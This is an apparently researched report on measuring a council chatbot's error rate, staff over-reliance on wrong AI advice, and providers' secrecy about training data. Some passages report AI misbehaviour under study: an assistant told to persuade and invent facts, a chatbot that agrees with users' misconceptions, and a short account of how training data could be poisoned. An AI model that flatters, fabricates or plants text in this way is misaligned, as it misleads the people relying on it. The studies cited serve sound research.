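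Marking more drafts narrows the interval, but slowly. If the council marked 800 drafts and found 40 wrong, the interval would run from 3.7% to 6.7%, so four times the marking halves its width. The extra effort is probably better spent on topics that look error-prone. Suppose that 20 of the 200 drafts were about parking and four of them were wrong. The error rate for parking would be 20%, compared with about 3% for the other topics, but its interval would run from 8% to 42%. The council should test a fresh batch of parking letters before drawing conclusions, since the highest error rate in one sample may be partly due to chance.

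The formula accounts only for chance variation in which drafts were sampled. It assumes that the drafts are a random sample and that one error does not make another more likely. If the 200 drafts were 20 variations on each of ten standard letters, a single misunderstood rule could cause errors in 20 drafts, and the true uncertainty would be much greater.

### Asking the same question again

A chatbot can answer the same question correctly one day and wrongly the next, because models normally choose their words partly at random and because users may phrase it differently. AA-Omniscience runs each question once per model. In a data analysis test, Artificial Analysis runs every task five times and uses a stricter measure that requires all five answers to be correct.

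The two approaches can give very different results. A 5% error rate on a single try could mean that the chatbot gets the same 5% of questions wrong every time. It could also mean that every question has a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer each time it is asked. In that case, if twenty employees ask the same question, there is a 64% chance that at least one gets a wrong answer.

If the errors always concern the same questions, Veldhaven can identify those topics and keep the chatbot away from them. If the errors are random, no list of forbidden topics will help, and a question the chatbot answered correctly in the test may get a wrong answer next week. To find out which is true, the council can take 40 of its 200 requests, including the ten that produced errors, and put each one to the chatbot five times in different words. It should not use this second test to revise the 5% error rate,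 because the officer included the failures on purpose.

### How a test can go wrong

Easy questions make every chatbot look good. Fan and colleagues point out that GPT-5-thinking with web search gets 95.1% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. About 3% of the test's own reference answers are thought to be wrong, which leaves little room to tell a good model from a better one. A council that tests chatbots on its opening hours will have the same difficulty telling them apart.

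Hard questions, by contrast, tend to overstate how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. When Artificial Analysis updated AA-Omniscience, it removed questions that had become too easy, and most models' scores fell although the models had not changed. Benchmark designers need difficult questions to tell leading models apart, but employees mostly ask ordinary ones. Fable's 12% is therefore a poor guide to its error rate in any particular office.

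The answer key can be wrong too. Churilov first checked package names against lists from 2025, which lacked packages registered since then. He also counted some correct code as wrong because the name a programmer types to use a package can differ from the package's own name. When he checked the live registries in November 2026 and accounted for the differing names, every model's rate dropped by about a fifth. Veldhaven would repeat the first mistake if its officer took the correct answers from last year's leaflet.

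Machine graders can do 33 hours of human marking in a few minutes. The judge that Fan and colleagues built agreed with human markers on 87.9% of the content checks, which was better than two alternatives they tried. That may be good enough when a third of the claims are wrong, but it is much less suitable when errors are rare. If a grader caught eight of Veldhaven's ten wrong drafts and mistakenly failed 5% of the other 190, it would report about 18 wrong drafts, or 9%, and more than half of those would be fine. A sensible compromise is to have the machine flag suspicious drafts and have people check those, along with a random sample of the ones it passed.

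A new grader can also give the same model a different score. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that scores rose slightly after it upgraded its grading models.

It is sometimes unclear which model gave an answer. Claude Fable has safeguards that pass some requests to another model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 9% of the AA-Omniscience questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that another tester, Vals AI, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included the substitute's answers and one that counted every refusal as a failure. The first set is closer to what a deployer's users would experience, provided the deployer's product uses the same substitute.

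The most common problem may be that the model changes after the test. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and announced the model's second successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some model names do not identify a fixed version. Churilov could record a specific version for four of his five models, but for DeepSeek's he had only a general label, which a provider can reassign to a newer model.

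Veldhaven should therefore ask its provider to announce changes, and keep the 200 requests so it can rerun them. Because the requests are the same, the markers can concentrate on the drafts whose result changed. Suppose that after an update, 11 drafts change from correct to wrong and three from wrong to correct, raising the error rate from 5% to 9%. If the new model were no better or worse than the old one, a split at least that uneven would happen about 6% of the time. That is a good reason to mark another 200 drafts before letting all 600 employees use the new version, though it doesn't prove a decline.

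## Measuring how often people accept wrong answers

If 5% of Veldhaven's 3,000 monthly drafts contain an error that matters, employees will see about 150 wrong drafts a month. The number that reach residents depends on how many the employees catch. No benchmark can measure that, because a parking officer might notice a wrong deadline that a new receptionist would miss. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people wrong advice and counting how often they follow it.

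### Right advice, wrong advice and no advice

Counting how often people agree with a chatbot reveals little, because agreeing is sensible when the chatbot is usually right. An experiment has to separate the cases where the advice is right from those where it is wrong. In the most informative design, each person first answers alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. The researcher can then calculate two shares:

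over-reliance = cases where she switched to the wrong answer ÷ cases where she was right alone and the advice was wrong

under-reliance = cases where she kept her wrong answer ÷ cases where she was wrong alone and the advice was right

Someone who always follows the advice has an over-reliance of 100% and an under-reliance of 0%, and the reverse is true for someone who always ignores it. A deployer wants both rates to be low and needs to measure both, because an intervention that makes staff suspicious of everything will reduce over-reliance but increase under-reliance.

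When the answers are numbers, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

weight = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If an employee guesses that a permit takes 20 days, sees the chatbot's figure of 40 and settles on 30, she has moved halfway to the chatbot's figure and given the advice a weight of 0.5. The weight measures how much the advice changed her estimate, whether or not the change made it more accurate.

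Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, used a simpler design, comparing people who had a chatbot with people who did not. In their first experiment, 359 people attempted seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Of the participants, 121 worked alone and 238 could consult ChatGPT. Hidden instructions made ChatGPT give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others.

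People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People who could use the chatbot got 71.0% right when its answer was correct and 31.5% right when its answer was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones.

The 79.8% acceptance rate overstates the chatbot's influence, because people often think of these wrong answers by themselves. Those working alone got more than half the puzzles wrong. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better estimate of the harm, although it also covers puzzles on which people never opened the chatbot.

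A chatbot can help people on balance even if they accept most of its wrong answers. On these figures, the chatbot would have improved people's average score as long as it was right more than about 36% of the time. If it had been right 95% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 69% of the puzzles right, while still accepting four in five of the wrong answers it gave them.

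### Doctors, patients and pathologists

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

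Doctors whose ChatGPT recommendations contained planted errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the other doctors. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. After statistical adjustment, the differences were 14.0 and 18.3 percentage points, respectively. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT. Some doctors therefore probably never saw the planted errors, and the effect on those who did may have been larger. Because every doctor had access to ChatGPT, the trial cannot show whether those with flawed recommendations would have done better with none.

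Members of the public can also fail to use good advice. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 UK adults and asked them to imagine they were at home, name the conditions they suspected and decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use.

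When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, and people without an assigned chatbot did better. One problem was that users left out symptoms. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message contained only part of the necessary information. Users also under-relied on the chatbots, which still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, about twice as often as users included one in their final answers.

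The users were also poor at telling good suggestions from bad ones. Of the conditions the chatbots mentioned, 34.0% were correct. Of those users listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the chatbot's suggestions at random. (These figures were first published in February 2026, and the journal issued a *Publisher Correction* in April.) The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are old, and a newer chatbot might ask about the missing symptoms, but the user would still have to recognise which suggestion fits.

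Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested 28 people who work in pathology, most with more than 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI system's estimates beside the images. The AI was a working image-recognition model, not a chatbot, and it made substantial errors on about half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it and the true percentage were both above or both below 25%, the threshold for a type of DNA sequencing.

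In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates (7%), a participant who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold when the AI was wrong. In another 29, correct advice turned a wrong estimate into a right one. Overall, the AI still improved the estimates, reducing the average error from about 14 percentage points to 12.

The 7% can't be compared directly with Shaw and Nave's 80% because the two have different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all the assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right and those where the participant had been wrong from the start. If the participant had been right and the AI wrong in 140 of the 560, for example, over-reliance would be 38/140, or 27%. Some of the 38 estimates might also have changed without the AI. No group repeated the task unaided, so the study can't rule this out.

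### The case that experiments exaggerate

In many experiments on automation bias, people do tasks they neither know nor care about. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviews experiments in which AI helped people analyse data. It counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four, the participants were experts doing tasks from their own field.

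Five of the studies that found automation bias recruited people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, and gave them tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly. Two more studies recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as labelling medical articles by topic. The three that gave experts realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias. Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the effect in the other studies may come from participants having no reason to review the advice properly.

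The argument is good, but it rests on few studies. Most of the systems were not chatbots, and the studies differ in too many ways for a count of nine against four to isolate the effect of stakes. The count is also a little unreliable, since the breakdown of the nine adds up to ten.

Experts doing familiar tasks can still follow bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were much less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

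The radiologists and the doctors in Pakistan were doing tasks similar to their usual work, but no real patient depended on the result, so low stakes could explain part of their behavior. In a council, I expect an employee's knowledge of the subject to matter as much as her job title. A parking officer checking a letter about fines resembles the experts in Ziadeh and Knoche's review. When she asks the chatbot about building permits, she is closer to the online workers, except that she has a reason to care whether the answer is right.

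### What raises and lowers acceptance

People seem to accept fewer wrong answers when they have a reason to care about being right. In a third experiment by Shaw and Nave, with 450 participants, half earned 20-cent bonuses and learned at once whether each answer was right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, the share of wrong advice that people rejected rose from 20% to 42%. Acceptance therefore fell from 80% to 58%, which is a large improvement but still more than half. The experiment combined money with feedback, so their separate effects are unknown, and neither is quite the same as having to explain a wrong letter to a resident.

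Two studies found little evidence that time pressure makes people accept wrong answers more often. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, with 485 participants, people who asked for an answer and got a wrong one followed it 72.3% of the time when they had 30 seconds per puzzle and 74.6% of the time when they had no limit. Rosbach and colleagues gave their participants ten seconds for half the images and found 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it. But the estimates in those cases missed the true percentage by an average of 28 points with the countdown, compared with 19 points without it.

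Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that a countdown poorly reproduces the pressure of a backlog. In both experiments, people could check the advice only by thinking harder or looking again. An employee checking a deadline has to find the by-law, which takes several minutes, and she may skip this when she has sixty letters to finish. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of people supervising AI agents, participants checked less when time was short, when little was at stake, or when the generated code was too long or unfamiliar to inspect.

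Conversation also makes wrong advice more persuasive. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), 420 psychology students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and rated their confidence. Each student then received advice on five of the questions. On the first four, the advice was either always right or always wrong. On the fifth, it always contradicted a correct answer that the student was, on average, 95% sure of. Some students got the advice in a conversation with an assistant running on GPT-4.5, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Half the students learned the correct answer after each question. The table shows the share who abandoned their correct answer on the fifth.

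| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Overall, 42% of students gave up a correct answer after a conversation, compared with 17% after a hint. This supports the suspicion that fluent text makes people more likely to accept wrong answers, although a conversation adds arguments as well as fluency. The researchers had told the assistant to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to make things up. An office chatbot has no such instruction, so people might accept its wrong answers less often.

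A chatbot can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, 2025) compared a chatbot that endorsed novices' misconceptions with one that corrected them, and found that novices over-relied more on the agreeable one and did worse work with it. A chatbot might likewise agree with an employee who types "the limit is thirty days, isn't it?" even if the limit is different.

A chatbot can lead people to answer a question when they would otherwise have admitted that they did not know, and before-and-after designs miss this effect. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found it even though the advice was usually wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. For example, a council receptionist who would have transferred a call to the parking team may now answer the question herself.

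### Do people miss more errors when errors are rare?

People may check a chatbot's answers less as it improves, and so lose part of the gain. This worry comes partly from research on people who watch for rare signals. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), that research shows that observers detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and the watch grows longer. The finding may not apply to reading a letter before sending it, which is a different task from watching a screen for hours.

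The experiment by Jones and colleagues is more directly relevant. Among students who talked with the assistant and received feedback, those who had seen it get everything right were about three times as likely to abandon a correct answer as those who had seen it get everything wrong. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, since the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. In an earlier experiment with 123 students, students sided with the always-right assistant in 80% of disagreements on the first question, before it had any record. Trust mostly started high and fell when people discovered errors.

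That suggests a slightly different mechanism from boredom. People become careful when they find out that the chatbot was wrong, which happens less often with a better chatbot. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* reported checking more closely after a visible failure, but the effect appeared short-lived. If employees never learn about errors, a better model might not change their behaviour at all. The harm would then fall in proportion to the error rate, though from a higher starting point.

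None of these experiments compares a chatbot that is wrong 5% of the time with one that is wrong 1% of the time. Jones and colleagues compared perfect records with very poor ones over four questions. It is plausible that people are more likely to miss errors when errors are rarer, but the size of this effect at the error rates a council would see is unknown.

Arithmetic can limit the worry. Suppose employees accept 40% of wrong drafts, so that 3,000 × 5% × 40% = 60 go out each month. A new model then cuts the error rate to 1%:

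| Acceptance rate with the new model | Wrong drafts sent per month |
|---|---|
| Still 40% | 12 |
| Rises to 60% | 18 |
| Rises to 100% | 30 |

Even if employees stopped checking, the council would send half as many wrong drafts as before. It would send fewer than before at any new error rate below 2% (5% × 40%), however little employees checked. But if the error rate fell only to 3%, accepting 67% of wrong drafts instead of 40% would cancel the gain.

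The same effect makes the published acceptance rates hard to apply to other settings. The researchers made the advice wrong far more often than a good chatbot's would be, for instance in about half the puzzles and three of the doctors' six cases. These experiments understate acceptance in an office if people are less careful when errors are rare, but overstate it if Ziadeh and Knoche are right about low stakes. A deployer has no good way to tell from the literature which effect is larger.

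### What a staff survey can and cannot show

Asking employees whether they check the chatbot's answers would be much cheaper, but it cannot measure the acceptance rate, because an employee who passed on a wrong deadline without noticing cannot report it. Even if 90% of staff said they always check, the council would not know how many errors they catch. A survey can show which tasks employees use the chatbot for, whether they have time to check its answers and whether they know where to find the correct rule.

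People's opinions of a chatbot are also a poor guide to how they use it. In a second experiment by Jones and colleagues, 128 students received no feedback. They noticed some difference between the assistants, rating the always-right one 3.0 and the always-wrong one 4.0 on a seven-point scale of how often the assistant was wrong. Yet they sided with the always-wrong assistant in 89% of the final disagreements, compared with 90% for the always-right one. In Bo's study, novices rated the agreeable and corrective chatbots as equally helpful and reliable, although their work was worse with the agreeable one.

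Confidence can also be a misleading measure of accuracy. Shaw and Nave's participants were 11.7 percentage points more confident in their answers when they had access to the chatbot, even though about half its answers were wrong. If Veldhaven asked employees how sure they were of their letters, it might mistake the chatbot's effect on their confidence for a sign of quality.

### Planting errors in Veldhaven

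Veldhaven therefore runs a seeded-error test. The policy officer picks 50 employees at random from those who will use the chatbot for drafting. Over two weeks, each receives 20 drafts to check and send. Two of the drafts contain a planted error, and the other 18 are correct.

She uses the errors from the ten wrong drafts that the markers found in the accuracy test, because errors she invented might be easier or harder to spot than the chatbot's own. Each wrong draft goes to ten employees, so that one unusually obvious mistake does not dominate the result. Each employee sees two errors in 20 drafts, which is twice the 5% rate she expects in normal use, but matching that rate with two errors would mean giving each employee 40 drafts.

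The drafts look like ordinary work, because employees who think they are doing an exercise may put in more or less effort than usual. Every letter in the test goes to a holding mailbox, where the officer corrects it before it reaches a resident. An employee accepts an error if she sends the letter with the false statement intact, even if she has improved the wording around it. Correcting the statement, deleting it or asking a colleague about it counts as catching it. The officer also counts how often employees replace a correct detail with a wrong one, because too much suspicion can lead to this mistake.

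The test requires some deception, so Veldhaven needs the employees' consent. Jones and colleagues told participants in advance that the study involved deception and that they would receive a full explanation afterwards. Their university's ethics board had approved the research. Employees are in a weaker position than volunteers because it is hard to refuse an employer, so Veldhaven should discuss the plan with staff representatives, let people decline without giving a reason, and keep individual results from managers and out of appraisals. It can tell participants that some drafts in the coming months will contain planted errors, without saying which ones. That warning will probably make them more careful, so the measured rate may be too low.

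Veldhaven should debrief each employee as soon as she finishes, showing her the two errors and the right rules. Otherwise, she may repeat a planted deadline to the next resident who calls. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, students' confidence on the final question rose from 21% to 76% after the conversation, while their accuracy went from 51% to 47%. They would have left more confident but no better informed if the researchers had not given them all the correct answers.

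A council with a public chatbot could recruit volunteers and give them invented problems, as Bean and colleagues did, because it could not plant errors in real residents' answers. It should not use a second chatbot in place of the volunteers. When Bean and colleagues tried this, the simulated patients did better than the real people, and their results were only weakly related to the real people's.

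Veldhaven's 50 employees meet 100 planted errors and accept 40 of them, an acceptance rate of 40%. The Wilson interval runs from about 31% to 50%. That calculation treats the 100 results as independent, but each employee supplied two of them, and someone who misses one error is more likely to miss the other. The usual correction divides the sample size by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

- m is the number of planted errors per person, here 2.
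- ρ is the correlation between one person's results. It is 0 if missing one error is unrelated to missing the other, and 1 if everyone either catches both or misses both.

If ρ were 1, the 100 results would give only as much information as 50 independent ones, and the interval would widen to about 28% to 54%. The correct interval's width is probably between those of the two intervals.

The officer can estimate ρ by counting how many employees missed both errors. If the results were independent, she would expect about eight people to miss both, 24 to miss one and 18 to miss none. Suppose she finds 15, ten and 25 instead. The total is still 40, but ρ is about 0.58 and the interval runs from 29% to 52%. Half the employees caught both errors, while 15 people accounted for 30 of the 40 misses. Before concluding that those 15 are careless, she should check whether they had more letters to handle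 than the others or were checking letters about rules they had never worked with.

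## Why providers rarely disclose training data

Veldhaven can measure its chatbot's errors, and how many of them employees catch, without the provider's help. But it relies on the provider to disclose what the model was trained on, and most providers say very little. This is partly because developers lose track of where text came from while they assemble it. They also withhold facts they do know, because publishing them could lead to a lawsuit or help a competitor.

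### How much companies disclose

The most thorough measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other American universities have published since 2023. (A foundation model is a large model on which companies can build many products.) In the third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Twenty of these concern data, such as whether a company names its five largest sources of licensed data or states how much data it used. Two researchers scored each company independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores or disclose more, which raised the average by nearly ten points.

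Even so, the average was only 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024. Two of the weakest areas were data acquisition (where the data came from and on what terms) and data properties (its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can inspect or reproduce it). "Open" in the last column means anyone can download the model's weights.

| Company | Overall score | Data acquisition | Data properties | Weights |
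|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 100% | 100% | Open |
| Writer | 72 | 58% | 40% | Closed |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | 92% | 0% | Open |
| Anthropic | 46 | 25% | 0% | Closed |
| Google | 41 | 33% | 0% | Closed |
| Amazon | 39 | 17% | 0% | Closed |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8% | 0% | Closed |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 17% | 20% | Open |
| Meta | 31 | 33% | 20% | Open |
| Alibaba | 26 | 17% | 20% | Open |
| Mistral | 18 | 0% | 0% | Closed |
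| Midjourney | 14 | 0% | 0% | Closed |
| xAI | 14 | 0% | 0% | Closed |
| Average | 41 | 31% | 15% | |

(The paper prints two different overall scores for Anthropic and for Meta. The ones here are those that reproduce the published average.)

Without IBM, the average score for data properties would be 8%. Confidentiality clauses in licensing contracts do not explain the low scores, because the researchers generally gave a company the point if it clearly stated that a contract prevented disclosure. Microsoft, which sells the Copilot assistants that several Dutch authorities use, declined to take part. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, so a buyer cannot tell whether a model did well on a benchmark because the questions were in its training data.

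The 17-point fall exaggerates how much individual companies changed. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers wrote 55 new ones and reworked the other 36, making several of them stricter. The set of companies changed too. The nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 points in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of six. Most of the remaining difference comes from four newcomers, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI, which averaged less than 22.

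Even those six points partly reflect who prepared each company's report. All nine companies submitted their own in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025, so the researchers compiled theirs from public information. Companies whose reports the researchers compiled scored about half as much as those that submitted their own. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30%, which is perhaps a clearer sign of declining openness than the scores. Some facts did disappear, though. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data as 1.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

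Stanford had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026, and press reports of a fall to 40 "in 2026" repeat the 2025 result. The scores therefore describe models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which their makers have since replaced. The scores also predate enforcement of the EU's disclosure rules.

### From web page to training corpus

Suppose Veldhaven's website has a page that gives the deadline for contesting a parking fine, with a copyright notice at the bottom. A crawler has to find the page before it can reach a model. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most developers use web data that at least partly overlaps with Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly snapshots of part of the web. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also run their own crawlers. Orr (2026) points out in *What Training Dataset Transparency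 Mandates Hide* that outsiders don't know how those crawlers choose pages, and that such choices can favour older, well-linked, English-language sites that belong to institutions.

The developer then extracts the text from the page and filters it. The pipeline in *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) keeps only documents that a classifier confidently identifies as English or Chinese, so it would drop a page in Dutch. It also removes navigation bars and other boilerplate, which could easily include the copyright notice. Other filters select for quality. CCNet, a widely used pipeline, does this with small language models that its developers trained on Wikipedia. *OPEN-1B* (2026), which describes a training run that outsiders can audit in full, took one of its collections from pages that software had rated for educational value. A notice about parking fines would probably get a low rating, and *OPEN-1B*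 kept only about a quarter of the pages.

The next step is deduplication, in which developers remove most repeated copies of a page. *LLM360 K2* (2025) explains that the same page turns up in many snapshots and that people repost popular articles on many sites. Standard software also discards nearly identical documents, which could be a problem for local rules. If Veldhaven and 200 other councils adapted their pages from one template, the software might treat them all as copies and keep only a page with another council's deadline. The developer could then truthfully say that it had collected Veldhaven's page, even though the model was never trained on it.

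Developers keep limited records as they collect training data. The pipeline in the *xGen-small Technical Report* (2025) first stores each document with its web address, the time of the crawl, its language and a digital fingerprint. These records can trace a page to its source but do not include its licence. Anyone who later wants to know the licence has to return to the site, which may have changed or closed. *MixtureVitae* (2025) aimed to favour text with permissive licences, but had to infer the licences by using lists of government and other known sites and searching pages for terms such as "CC-BY-SA". Such a term may apply only to one photograph on the page.

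Finally, the developer mixes several collections. *OPEN-1B* combined four public collections into a dataset of about 450 billion tokens, roughly 80% of them from the web. It relied on the quality filtering their makers had already done, and did not remove the overlap between two of the collections. Even a fully auditable project therefore inherits other people's decisions. Orr adds that developers improvise when they build datasets, then document them as though they had followed an orderly plan.

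Commercial developers add text from outside the open web, such as articles they license from publishers, answers they pay people to write, and users' conversations. They also use text generated by another model, which depends partly on that model's training data. If that model's maker keeps its data secret, the origins of the generated text cannot be traced any further.

A developer may be unable to list every copyright holder or say which licence covered each page. But it knows how many tokens it used and which publishers it pays, and if it ran a language classifier on every document, it can count the languages. Most of the companies in the index disclosed none of this, so they must have preferred to withhold these basic facts.

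### Trade secrets

Anthropic said the information was "proprietary" for 27 of the 100 indicators. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with details of a model's design and a summary of its training data, could help competitors work out its approach.

The argument that disclosure helps competitors has some force for training data. IBM put the cost of one of its Granite models at about $10 million, of which $4 million went on processing data and only $2 million on the final pre-training run. A competitor who could copy the filters and data proportions would save a lot of money, but would learn much less from the names of the five largest sources.

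Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) reply in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor requested, that companies could, with little harm to themselves, publish whatever their competitors already know and give more sensitive information to the government in confidence. Bommasani also helps lead the transparency index, so he is hardly neutral. But only the companies can say what their competitors know, and they have a strong incentive to claim that their competitors know nothing.

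xAI challenged California's training-data law, which requires a high-level summary of the data, arguing that it forces the company to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. According to Orr, a federal court denied the challenge in March 2026, and xAI is appealing.

### Disclosure as evidence

The risk of copyright lawsuits may deter disclosure more than competition does. Someone who sues over training has to show that the developer copied her work, and a published list of sources could be her evidence. Without one, most people cannot tell whether they have a case. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026) cites a survey for the British government in which 22% of artists reported that developers had used their work for AI training and 63% were unsure. British law does not require developers to publish which copyrighted works they used.

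*Bartz v. Anthropic* shows how much money a list of its training data could cost a provider. A group of authors sued Anthropic over books it had used for training. In June 2025 a federal judge in California held that the training itself was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but that downloading pirated books to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books.

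The company's liability depended on where it got its copies, which the index's data acquisition indicators cover. The payment rose with the number of titles, so a list of titles would have shown roughly how much the company owed. Any lawyer at another AI company who followed the case would probably have advised against publishing such a list.

Secrecy protects providers only partly, because a model's answers can also be evidence of what it was trained on. In a case brought by GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters, a Munich court ruled in November 2025 that OpenAI had infringed the copyright in German song lyrics, which ChatGPT reproduced in reply to simple prompts. Prompting works for famous lyrics that a model has memorised nearly word for word, but it's unlikely to help someone who wrote a little-known novel, who therefore has more need of a list of the training data.

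Providers may fear lawsuits even if they have done nothing wrong, because the law is unsettled and even a company that expects to win has to pay legal fees. But some of the training data is probably unlawful. Respondents to a US Copyright Office inquiry reported that training datasets commonly include pirated works, and the Office notes that people sometimes deliberately remove copyright information from datasets. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio and colleagues warn that secrecy can hide the use of unlicensed material. Nearly all large companies are secretive about their data, so a particular company's silence is weak evidence that it used unlicensed material.

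A vague disclosure would carry less legal risk but be nearly useless. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) makes this criticism of statements about whether a dataset contains copyrighted material. Copyright covers most writing on the web, so for a large crawl the answer is almost always yes. The paper also points out that disclosure would not protect creators if courts decide that training on their work is fair use. Companies would then have less reason to hide their sources.

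### Personal data and planted text

Training data from the web and from users' conversations contains names, addresses and medical details. Developers can remove some of these details. For example, *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes software that replaced email and IP addresses with random ones. But software that looks for patterns of characters will miss a sentence about a neighbour's illness.

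Privacy is a good reason not to publish training data, but a poor reason not to describe it. A company can say that it trains on conversations from its free chatbot without printing any of them. Bommasani and colleagues make the same point, but accept that privacy could become a problem if companies had to reveal internal data or detailed records of use. Secrecy can also work against the people whose privacy is at stake. Wan and colleagues found that several companies, including Alibaba, Amazon, Google, Meta and xAI, did not disclose in their privacy policies whether and how they would remove a user's data from their training data on request.

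Google says it withholds details of its training data because of the risk of poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful text where a developer is likely to collect it. If a provider announced that it copied an online encyclopedia on the first of every month, a vandal could change an article the night before and hope that nobody corrected it in time.

Bommasani and colleagues instead treat possible poisoning as a reason to disclose how companies acquire data. They argue from experience in computer security that obscurity is a weak defence. Outsiders who know the sources can look for planted text, and attackers can already guess that Common Crawl is one of the sources. Both sides have a point, but they may be thinking of different information. Publishing the collection schedule would mostly help attackers. Naming the main sources after training comes too late to help anyone poison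 that model, although it hints at what the developer will use for the next one.

### Companies and projects that disclose more

IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three highest scorers, all sell mainly to businesses. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers want more information because they take on some of the model's risks. IBM appeals to this concern in its advertising by contrasting its Granite models with others trained on pirated data. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports that IBM was the only company in the index to describe its training data well enough for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to give external parties such as auditors access to it. This is more disclosure than most deployers would need, and it does not require publishing the data.

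IBM's example shows that a commercial company can disclose its training data, but OpenAI or Google might lose more by doing so. A company that spends $10 million on a model has less to lose from imitators than one that spends far more, and it may face fewer lawsuits. Customers' demands don't fully explain IBM's disclosure, since Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored 39.

A provider may release a model's weights without disclosing its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba let anyone download their models but scored between 26 and 32. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the account of its data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

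A few non-commercial projects publish nearly everything about their models. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit organisation in Seattle, releases the training data for its OLMo models. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. Neither OLMo nor Apertus is among the strongest models available, but their makers had much less computing power than the leading companies, so it is unclear how much of the gap results from openness.

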